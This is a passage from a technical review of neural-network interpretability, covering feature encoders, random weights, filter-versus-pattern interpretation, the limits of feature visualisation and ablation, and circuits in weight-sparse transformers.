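fₖ = max(0, μ − zₖ)

where zₖ is the patch's distance from centre k and μ is its average distance from all the centres. About half of the features are then active, more strongly for closer centres. With 1,600 features, hard encoding scored 68.6% on CIFAR-10 and triangle encoding 77.9%. The centres were the same, so their pictures could not have predicted this difference of 9.3 points. The autoencoder scored 73.4% and the RBM 72.4%, which puts both between two versions of K-means.

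Layer size and sampling also affected accuracy, which generally rose as the number of features grew from 100 to 1,600. With 4,000 triangle features, it reached 79.6%. Moving the features across the image two pixels at a time instead of one lowered accuracy by at least 3 points. Patches of 6 by 6 pixels worked best overall, and 12 by 12 patches did no better than smaller ones. On NORB, all the methods scored between 96.2% and 97.2%, which Coates and colleagues took as a sign that the network's structure mattered more than the learning algorithm.

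In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) then combined each set of features with several encoders. Some features were noise, and others were whitened patches chosen at random from the training images. "Matching pursuit" represents each patch with a limited number of features during training, and if the limit is one, this is a form of clustering. The table gives accuracies on held-out parts of the CIFAR-10 training set.

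| Source of the 1,600 features | Usual encoder for that source | Sparse coding as encoder | Soft threshold as encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5% | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Randomly copied patches | 76.0% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse coding | 77.9% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Matching pursuit, one feature | 71.4% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| Matching pursuit, ten features | 75.3% | 79.0% | 79.4% |

The soft threshold subtracts a constant from each weighted sum and sets negative results to zero. It then does the same with the sign of the sum reversed, so each feature provides two activities. Replacing the usual encoder with this one adds 7.5 points for the features learned by clustering. With the soft threshold, copied patches and the best learned features differ by only 1.3 points.

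Noise features score about 5 points lower than copied patches with the same encoder, so the contents of the features matter. But useful features don't have to be learned. On the CIFAR-10 test set, copied patches with a soft threshold scored 79.1%, compared with 80.1% for the best learned set of the same size. On a harder version of NORB with cluttered backgrounds, copied patches scored 95.0% and sparse-coding features scored 94.1%, with sparse coding as the encoder for both.

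*Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* provides a possible reason why encoders matter so much. It compares a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with sigmoid units and a sparse-coding network, all trained on a million patches of natural images. All three learned oriented features like Gabor filters, but the sparse-coding units responded to striped patterns over a narrower range of angles than units in the other two networks. A sparse-coding unit's activity depends on competition from other units as well as on its own weights, so similar weight images can produce different hidden activities.

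### What random weights can do

Noise does surprisingly well in some architectures, and Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, offer a mathematical explanation. Their network applies a small filter f at every position in an image region x, squares the responses and adds them:

P(x) = Σᵢⱼ (f ∗ x)ᵢⱼ²

Here f ∗ x is the grid of filter responses. Suppose the filter wraps around at the edges of an n by n region, and its strongest frequency is not zero (uniform brightness). Saxe and colleagues prove that an image of fixed magnitude that maximises P is a pattern of stripes:

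x[m, s] = (√2/n) cos(2πmv/n + 2πsh/n + φ)

where m and s are pixel coordinates, v and h are the vertical and horizontal frequencies that are strongest in the filter, and φ can take any value. The proof rewrites the filter as a sum of waves. Squaring and adding the responses favours the strongest wave, so the best image puts all its contrast into that one.

Even a filter of pure noise has a strongest frequency, so the pooled unit prefers stripes of a certain width and angle. Because φ is free, the unit responds equally to shifted copies of those stripes. Both properties come from the architecture here, although people often attribute them to learned edge filters. Without wrapping, stripes are still close to optimal when the region is large compared with the filter.

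To test the explanation, Saxe and colleagues compared networks that used the same random filter at every position with networks that used a different random filter at each position. They tried 11 combinations of filter size, pooling size and step size on grey-scale versions of two datasets. Sharing the filter raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points on NORB and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

Saxe and colleagues also trained the same 11 architectures, first without labels and then with them. Training improved every one. The best trained network scored 59.5% on grey-scale CIFAR-10, against 53.2% for the best random one. Some of this gain may have come from the labels. But many trained networks did worse than random networks with a better architecture. A larger random-weight network scored 95.2% on NORB, within about two points of Coates and colleagues' best K-means result. Saxe and colleagues recommended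 that researchers report random-weight scores, so that readers can see how much the learning contributes.

Journé and colleagues compared learned filters with random weights in a single convolutional layer on CIFAR-10. A winner-take-all rule learned neat, Gabor-like filters, but they were no more useful for classification than random weights (62.7% accuracy against 63.9%). A softer form of competition, which also moved every unit except the most active one away from the image, reached 71.1%, close to the 72.4% for the same network trained entirely with labels. The softer rule did best with settings that produced a mixture of familiar filters and less standard ones.

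That result is compatible with Illing and colleagues' high score for Gabor filters. Illing and colleagues used a layer of 5,000 units whose filters had random orientations and sizes, while Journé and colleagues' layer applied 96 filters across the whole image. A layer with Gabor-like filters can therefore score well or poorly, depending on what else is in it.

### How much do oriented filters improve a code?

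Classification is only one use for a representation, and the original argument for localised features concerned efficient coding. Eichhorn and colleagues measured how much redundancy different linear filters remove from photographs. They used the multi-information

M = Σₖ H(yₖ) − H(y₁, …, y_N)

which is the sum of the entropies of the individual filter outputs minus the entropy of all the outputs together. It is zero if the outputs are independent. Eichhorn and colleagues scaled the filters so that the second term was the same for every method, because the joint entropy is very hard to estimate. They could then compare methods using only the entropies of single outputs.

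They compared independent components, which were localised and oriented, with a random decorrelation, which removes all pairwise correlations but mixes the filters at random, so they have no orderly shape. On grey patches of 7 by 7 pixels, random decorrelation reduced redundancy by 3.13 bits per component relative to raw pixels. Independent components removed another 0.08 bits, or 2.4% of their total reduction. This share was 3.2% on colour patches and remained about 3% for larger patches.

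A second test measured how well each method's probability model predicted new patches. On grey images, independent components beat the random decorrelation by 0.09 bits per component. Eichhorn and colleagues then tried a model with two adjustable parameters that depends only on the overall magnitude of a whitened patch, so rotating the filters does not change the probability it gives. This model beat the random decorrelation by 0.29 bits, more than three times the gain from independent components. Most of the structure that these models captured beyond pairwise correlations therefore did not depend on the filters' shapes.

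In a third test, they rounded the outputs, reconstructed the images and compared the error with the number of bits used. Principal components, whose filters extend across the whole patch, performed best, needing up to one bit per component less than independent components for the same error. Rounding divides the space of possible images into cells, and every image in a cell gets the same reconstruction. Perpendicular filters can produce cubic cells, while filters at other angles produce slanted cells, whose points lie farther from the centre on average, so rounding causes more error. In a two-dimensional example with the same number of bits, slanted cells raised the squared error from 0.42 to 0.99.

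These results weaken the argument that cells or hidden units have oriented fields because such fields greatly reduce redundancy. The results cover linear filters with no more outputs than inputs, so they do not directly apply to Olshausen and Field's larger sparse code or to strokes in digits. Squared error also gives every pixel difference equal importance, which may not suit an animal or a classifier. Eichhorn and colleagues note that the visual cortex has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres, so saving bits is unlikely to be the cortex's purpose.

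### Limits of the readout and of MNIST

Accuracies from different experiments are hard to compare because the readouts differ. With no hidden layer, a classifier on raw MNIST pixels scored 91.3% in Ravichandran and colleagues' 2024 study, 91.9% in Illing and colleagues' and 92.8% in Makhzani and Frey's. This 1.5-point range is about twice the range among all of Illing and colleagues' patch networks. The choice of classifier probably matters less once a hidden layer has separated the digits, but the remaining differences between networks are also small. At 98.5% accuracy, the standard error from a test set of 10,000 images is 0.12 points.

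MNIST is also an easy test of a representation. Illing and colleagues used labels to train a network with 1,000 hidden units on the first 25 principal components of each digit. Its error was 1.7%, compared with 1.5% for the same kind of network trained on all 784 pixels. The components are patterns that cover much of the frame, yet they preserve nearly all the information such a network needs to classify the digits. A high MNIST score therefore can't show that a layer has learned stroke-like features.

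Photographs separate methods better, but the single-layer scores on CIFAR-10 are now useful mainly for comparing features within one experiment, where the readout and architecture stay the same. Deeper networks have surpassed those scores. Journé and colleagues list one with 152 layers, trained with labels, that had reached 99.4% by 2020.

Recent work shows the same limits. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) cites 2025 results for SCFF, a method that learns features without labels and then trains a separate linear classifier. SCFF scored 98.70% on MNIST, slightly below Illing and colleagues' fixed Gabor filters, and 80.75% on CIFAR-10, about 25 points above them. The networks differ in many ways, but the MNIST results alone would not reveal the improvement.

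The result can also depend on the number of hidden units and whether each has to represent one class. *OscNet* (2025), which describes a network built from electronic oscillators, shows learned features alongside accuracies on MNIST. The networks had ten output units, one for each digit, and trained without labels. An autoencoder with one hidden layer scored 13.77%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Ravichandran and colleagues' autoencoder had reached 98.3% with 3,000 hidden units and a labelled readout. If each unit has to represent one class, the test favours prototypes, because a unit that detects a stroke shared by several digits can't identify any one of them by itself.

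A layer can also have low accuracy on its own and still be useful to the layers after it. The network in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* has three layers, all trained with labels, and normally adds the class scores from all three. On CIFAR-10, the first layer's scores alone gave 11.19% accuracy, close to guessing, while the sum gave about 80.7%. The deeper layers received information about the image only through the first layer, so it must have preserved much that was not reflected in its own accuracy.

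## Can a weight image mislead about what a unit does?

Unlike a readout score, which describes a whole layer, a weight image describes one unit. For a unit in the first layer, the image shows exactly how much each pixel adds to or subtracts from the weighted sum. It may not show what makes the unit active, though viewers usually read it that way. A unit may need a large weight on a pixel that has nothing to do with the feature it measures.

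### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers often train a linear classifier on recordings and read its weights as a map of the relevant activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed how this can go wrong. Their simplest example has two measurement channels, which could equally be two pixels:

x₁ = s + d

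x₂ = d

Here s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance, such as the heartbeat in a brain recording. Subtracting the second pixel from the first leaves s, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second pixel's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second pixel contains no signal.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal, from a *pattern*, which gives the strength of that signal in each channel. In this example the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). They proved that any set of linear filters has exactly one matching set of patterns, provided that the part of the data the patterns leave unexplained is uncorrelated with the extracted signals:

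A = ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹

The columns of W are the filters and the columns of A are the patterns. Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, and Σₛ is that of the extracted signals. Suppose s and d are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. The pixels then have variances of 5 and 4 and a covariance of 4, so the formula gives 5 − 4 = 1 for the first pixel and 4 − 4 = 0 for the second.

The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the average value of channel 1. Alone, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 has one of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because channel 2 helps cancel the noise in channel 1.

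Haufe and colleagues then simulated 64 channels in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal appeared in two corners, and a much stronger disturbance in one of those and in a third. The classifiers' filters had large weights in the third corner, where there was no signal. Across 100 datasets, the filters of an ordinary classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalizing absolute weights raised this to 0.65, and penalizing squared weights raised it to 0.76. Converting the filters with the formula raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99.

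The penalty on absolute weights made the filters sparse but did not remove the misleading weights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) explains that even a sparse model may need noise-cancelling weights to perform at its best. Zero weights can also mislead. If two pixels always have the same amount of ink, a unit can give one of them zero weight. Its filter is then (1, 0) and its pattern is (1, 1), so the pixel with zero weight contains the feature at full strength. Counting zero weights measures the sparsity of the filter, and Haufe and colleagues warn that a sparse filter can extract a signal present in many channels.

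Patterns can also mislead because, like an average of a unit's top images, they include whatever usually accompanies the feature, such as the stem of a 7 when the unit responds only to the bar. A pattern is therefore a better guide than the filter to what an image tends to contain when the unit is active, but a worse guide to what the unit computes.

Neither the filter nor the pattern can be worked out from the other without the data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, note that the same weights that cancel noise in one dataset would combine two separate pieces of evidence in a dataset with independent inputs. Brain researchers still convert filters to patterns for this reason. The 2026 study *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does so because raw weights are often assigned to sources with no relevant signal.

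### Encoder and decoder weights

The same distinction explains why an autoencoder's incoming and outgoing weights can look different. The encoder weights are filters. If they stay fixed and the decoder is linear, the decoder weights that minimise the squared reconstruction error are exactly the patterns given by the formula. This is why the earlier two-pixel autoencoder had incoming weights of (1, −1) and outgoing weights of (1, 0).

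By the same formula, a unit's two pictures are guaranteed to have the same shape only if the data vary equally in every direction. Otherwise they match only for some filters, such as principal components, because multiplying a principal component by Σₓ changes only its length.

Pictures of the decoder weights also don't show how much one feature interferes with another in the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to describe other networks. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) shows that feature j's effect on the encoder's score for feature i depends on i's encoder weights and j's decoder weights. Feature j can therefore interfere with i without i interfering with j, even though the overlap between their decoder weights is the same in both directions. Drawing the encoder weights as well at least makes such differences visible.

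### Thresholds, competition and real inputs

A weight image usually leaves out the unit's bias, so two units with the same image can respond to different inputs. Suppose a rectified unit has weights of 0.3 on the 20 pixels of a stroke and zero elsewhere. The full stroke then gives a sum of 6. Ink on any four of those pixels activates the unit if its bias is −1, but if its bias is −5.5, it needs ink on at least 19, which is nearly the complete stroke.

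*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) measured the importance of biases in 30 small networks trained to suppress a feature. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with the feature ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.540 after suppression, and restoring the biases raised it to 0.658. The encoder weights stayed fixed throughout, so pictures of them would have been identical at all three stages.

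When units compete, a unit's activity depends on the other units' weights as well as its own. BCPNN applies a softmax within each hypercolumn, and the learning rule that Journé and colleagues use applies one across the whole layer. In a standard softmax with two units, a unit with a weighted input sum of 5 has an output of 0.95 if the other unit's sum is 2, but 0.05 if it is 8. BCPNN's figure shows only a sample of the units, so it leaves out most of these competitors. The network of Journé and colleagues uses a different function to pass activity to the next layer, which also depends on the other units because it subtracts the layer's average.

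The image also doesn't show which inputs occur in the data. A unit might have positive weights on two strokes that people never write in the same digit. It could be read as detecting the combination, but in practice it responds to either stroke alone. Negative regions are also ambiguous, since they may cancel a disturbance, count as evidence against a feature, or help to represent a second feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports the last of these in autoencoders trained on 12 correlated artificial features. With six to ten hidden units, networks with rectification arranged features in pairs with opposite weights and used the rectification to keep them apart, while linear networks given the same data did not.

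### Pictures of deeper units

Visualising deeper units requires activation maximisation, the search for an input that drives a unit strongly. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who can modify a network can make the resulting pictures show almost anything. They used networks trained with labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

One of their methods adds a small "fooling circuit". Suppose one existing unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. A third unit, trained separately, distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that occur during the search. The circuit passes on the feather unit's activity for photographs and the doughnut unit's activity during the search. Its output unit therefore responds to feathers in ordinary use, but its picture shows a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues changed the pictures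 of all the units in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method needs no separate detector. The search usually produces much higher activations than any photograph, so the researchers added units that stay inactive for all the training images and become active only at those higher levels. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

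Most networks contain no such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified one. They generated a picture for each class, fed it into the network and compared the activities it produced with those produced by photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the picture for a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. This evidence comes from one network and one visualisation method, and a picture could differ from photographs in fine texture and still be informative. But the mismatch extended to middle layers, whose units supposedly respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such pictures to explore a network rather than to confirm claims about it.

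### Can people predict a unit's response?

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether these pictures help people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covered in a different place, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. As a guide, some participants had nine artificial pictures of the unit's preferred input, and others had nine photographs that strongly activated it. Other groups had a mixture of the two, photographs blurred outside the most important area, or no guide. Each group had 50 people recruited online.

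Random guessing would give 50%. Participants given the artificial pictures chose correctly in about 68% of trials, those given other kinds of guide in 66% to 67%, and those given no guide in 60%. Even without a guide, people could do better than chance by assuming, for instance, that covering the main object would matter most. The artificial pictures therefore improved accuracy by about eight points over no guide, and had no clear advantage over photographs. In an earlier experiment by the same group, where people chose which of two complete images activated a unit more, photographs helped more than artificial pictures.

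The control group is the most useful part of this design for judging weight images, because it got 60% right without seeing anything about the unit. Viewers who can say that a stroke-like unit will respond to a 7 may likewise be relying on what they know about sevens. The experiment used deep networks trained on photographs, so its percentages don't apply to strokes in the first layer.

### Why first-layer weights are safer

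First-layer weight images avoid most of these objections because they need no search. Geirhos and colleagues proved that even if someone knows which inputs drive a unit most and least, and how active it is for both, this is not enough to predict its other responses for most kinds of function. The result covers even a plain weighted sum of two or more pixels. For example, consider two units:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

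g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, both units have their maximum of 1 when both pixels are full and their minimum of 0 when both are blank. But if only the first pixel has ink, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Their optimal inputs are the same, while their weight images are clearly different. (Fixing the image's overall magnitude, as Erhan and colleagues did, would remove the problem here, because the optimal input would then be proportional to the weights.)

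A first-layer unit takes its input directly from the pixels, and its weight image contains every coefficient of the weighted sum. Displaying the weights requires no starting image or regularisation. The weights, bias and activation function are enough to compute the unit's response to any image exactly. If the units compete, the response also depends on the other units' weights and biases.

An accurate weight image can still lead a viewer to describe the unit wrongly. The viewer notices the strong region and names it, but can't add up 784 products by eye. Many faint weights can contribute as much to the sum as several strong ones.

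### Does removing a selective unit do more damage?

Even if a viewer correctly identifies what a unit responds to, the network may not need that unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from trained networks by fixing their activity at zero. They compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

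Here μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average activity for all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all of them.

On MNIST, in a network with two hidden layers, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095). On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding their optimal inputs, may give a misleading account of a network.

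Their result applies more directly to prototypes than to strokes. A unit that is fully active for sevens and inactive for every other digit has an index of 1. A unit that perfectly detects a stroke found in five of the ten digits has an index of only 0.38, although it may be just as easy to interpret. Morcos and colleagues caution that they did not measure selectivity for features. They also trained their networks with labels, so the result may not hold for unsupervised layers.

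Other removal studies complicate the picture:

- *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a unit can seriously reduce accuracy for particular classes. The study also compared units with random directions, which are random mixtures of a layer's units. Individual units were more specialised towards single classes, but their advantage in importance for overall accuracy was small.
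- Ukita found in 2018 that removing units with a strong preference for one orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective units, according to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). This is closer to the case of strokes.
- *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective units did more damage early in training than later, so the result can depend on when the test takes place.

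Redundancy is a general problem for tests that remove units. If three units detect the same stroke, removing one may change nothing, even if the network relies on that stroke. *Selectivity considered harmful* adds that removing units tests a network only after it has learned, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units.

### From a picture to a testable claim

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relies too heavily on intuition, and that an attractive picture can create a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They identify three assumptions that pictures of single units encourage: that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is representative of the network. They think researchers should still use intuition,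 but to form hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

The claim "this unit detects the bar of a 7" is hard to refute as it stands. A stronger version would predict that erasing the bar lowers the unit's activity in at least 90% of sevens, that erasing an equal length of the stem rarely does, and that removing the unit makes the readout confuse 7 with 1 more often. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets similar requirements for claims about the causes of a network's behaviour, namely a stable unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure. According to the paper, current causal methods still have structural problems in meeting these requirements.

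The easiest check is to show people a unit's weight image, ask them to rank new digits by how strongly each will activate the unit, and compare their results with those of a group that hasn't seen the image. If a viewer describes a first-layer unit's weights as a stroke, a program can also test that description directly by keeping only the weights in the stroke's region, setting the others to zero and recalculating the unit's activity on test digits. If the new activities differ greatly from the real ones, the stroke is an incomplete description of the unit.

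Removing the unit then tests whether the network uses the feature. The readout should stay fixed, since retraining it could hide the damage, and the researcher should predict beforehand which digits the removal will affect. *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (Chindemi and Grewe, 2026) proposes a similar standard for the set of weights that carries out a function. Removing the set should impair that function and leave unrelated ones largely intact. Units with similar weight images should also be removed together, in case they duplicate one another. The value that replaces a unit's activity matters too, because Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activity did more damage than fixing them at zero.

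A drop in accuracy after removing a hidden unit doesn't prove that the unit carries information about the digit. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that removing a noise-cancelling input also lowers accuracy. The inputs to a linear readout are the hidden activities, so a hidden unit can be important solely because it cancels noise in other units.

Comparing a unit with random controls shows whether the named feature explains anything beyond what the layer would do anyway. Leavitt and Morcos describe why such controls matter for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a decision. Several methods produced nearly identical maps after researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones. A stroke-like unit can be compared with an untrained unit that has weights in a patch of the same size, or with a random direction in the same layer's activities,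 which draws on the same information without following any single unit. If removing random directions of similar strength causes the same confusions between 7 and 1, the damage from removing the unit is no evidence that it has a special role in recognising the bar.

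## Does weight sparsity make deep networks easier to understand?

A unit's weights can be drawn as an image only if they apply to pixels. Most units in a deep network take their input from other hidden units, and the first layer of a language model receives pieces of text, so there is usually no image to draw. We can still count the zeros in any layer and make the same inference, that a unit with few connections should compute something simple and a person should be able to trace that computation through the network.

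### Pruning an image network

Pruning deletes weights from a trained network, usually the smallest ones. Many networks can lose about 90% of their weights and stay just as accurate. Deleting these spare weights should make more units understandable if the weights only obscure what the units do, but fewer if the network needs the spare capacity to give each concept its own unit. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) tested both ideas on ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained with labels to classify ImageNet photographs.

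In each round, they removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights were left and accuracy still matched the original network's. With 10% left, accuracy was about a point lower, and it fell more steeply with further pruning. They removed individual weights rather than whole units, so every version had the same number of units to inspect.

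To count the understandable ones, Frankle and Bau used network dissection, which relies on images whose pixels people have labelled with colours, textures, objects and scenes. The method marks the area A where a unit's activity is in its top 0.5% and compares it with the area C that carries a given label. The unit matches the concept if

|A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C| > 0.05

This is a lenient criterion. If both areas cover 100 pixels, an overlap of ten is enough, because 10/190 is 0.053.

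Among 2,048 units in the last group of layers, the number that matched a concept barely changed in any of the three training runs until accuracy began to fall. Pruning never raised the number. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before.

A network with no zero weights and one with 83% zero weights can have equally many units that match concepts, which is evidence against treating a high count of zeros as a sign of understandable units. But network dissection only measures what a unit responds to, not how hard it would be to explain that response from the unit's connections. Many connections remain after pruning on this scale. A filter that covers 3 by 3 positions in 512 channels has 4,608 weights, and would still have about 460 if a tenth of them remained.

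### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training language models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in a thousand was non-zero. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one. It needs no human labels because the text supplies the right answer.

Their models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called channels, which its layers read and update in turn. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The neurons in the other layers, called MLP layers, are ordinary hidden units that read the channels at one token and write their results back to them. In a dense transformer with 2,048 channels, every neuron reads all of them, whereas a neuron with sparse weights reads and writes only a few.

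After each ordinary training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls from 100% to the target over the first half of training. The program still calculates updates for weights at zero, so a lost connection can return. It also avoids leaving a neuron with fewer than four non-zero weights, which reduces the number of dead neurons. As in BCPNN, the designers set the number of zeros and training determines their positions, so the question is what the network does with the connections it keeps.

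Gao and colleagues constrained the activities as well as the weights, letting only about a quarter of the activities at each point in the network be non-zero. They found that some activity sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and interpretability. Sparser weights alone also made the activities in the main channels sparser, as measured by kurtosis.

To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 small tasks in the programming language Python, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, whichever opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit is a set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads or writes a channel) and the non-zero weights between them. The search minimises

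task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how much each extra node costs. Every node outside the circuit stays at its average activity over the training text. The standard target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token.

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

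The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active at both single and double opening marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it raises the probability of the matching closing mark. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit. A person could check all 41, whereas a dense neuron has too many connections to check individually.

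A second circuit led to a more demanding test. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, from 0.2 for two open brackets among ten tokens to 0.05 for two among 40. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, and even the complete network made this error. Stray open brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error.

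Predicting mistakes on inputs that played no part in finding the circuit is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone. The long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, so studying the sparse model had revealed something about them.

However, the tidy examples are favourable cases. The researchers chose three tasks because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each circuit. Their account of bracket counting omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections between them. They thought this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. In more complicated tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

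### What the zeros cost

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability. In a model of fixed size, having fewer non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both circuit size and predictions, because the same connections could be spread over more neurons. But Gao and colleagues struggled to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and they doubt that this kind of training will ever produce a leading model.

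Leo Gao discusses the trade-off of weight sparsity in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. The advantage is that a zero weight guarantees that two components do not interact directly. In a dense network, unrelated components can still have a weight between them because they share channels. Gao calls the sacrifice required to remove these interference weights "terrible", and considers the need to train a new model a drawback.

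One way around this problem is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. Gao and colleagues tried this in two cases. In the first, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then gave a much higher probability to the other mark. The method worked less well in the second case, which concerned whether a line of code should end in a colon.

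### When pruning invents a circuit

Finding a small circuit that performs a task does not prove that the network performs the task that way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. On two tasks that involve matching pronouns to names, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

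Drori then tested the search on a task that no network would have learned. The next word had to be "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. The nonsense task should need more nodes, since the model didn't have that skill, but 30 is still very few.

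The search can do this because it selects what to remove as well as what to keep. The network also rescales its activities just before the final prediction. Suppose a node contributes 1 unit towards the right word, out of a total of size 50. If pruning shrinks the total to 5, rescaling makes the same contribution ten times as influential. When Drori held the scale at its value in the complete network, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger.

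Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned and complete networks. One appeared to detect questions in the pruned network, but in the complete network its activity at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question. A label based on the pruned circuit would therefore have been wrong for the complete network.

In another experiment, the model had to refer back to the first of two people with "him" or "her". All the prompts in the pruning search had one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not fit the second person. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 runs with a low enough loss. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero.

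Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori mostly removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Even so, the experiments weaken the comparison of circuit sizes, because a smaller circuit may only be a more successful shortcut. They cast less doubt on the bracket prediction, which held in the complete network.

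### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights without choosing tasks. They set a single weight to zero, ran the model on ordinary text and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then read the most affected passages and wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

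To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They repeated the calculation with the weight restored everywhere except where the rule applied. The score is the smaller of the first recovery and one minus the second. For example, if restoring the weight where a rule applies repairs 90% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repairs 5%, the score is 0.90. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of all tokens. The limit on tokens excludes the trivial rule that the weight always matters.

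| Model | Zero weights | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | About 99% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | About 98% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | No constraint | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | No constraint | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to non-zero weights. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text, and the sparse one has about six times the share of explained weights. The two right-hand columns also show why explanations need to be tested on new text. In Pythia-70m, 12% of the weights seemed to have an explanation when judged on the passages the rules were based on, but almost none of those explanations worked on new text.

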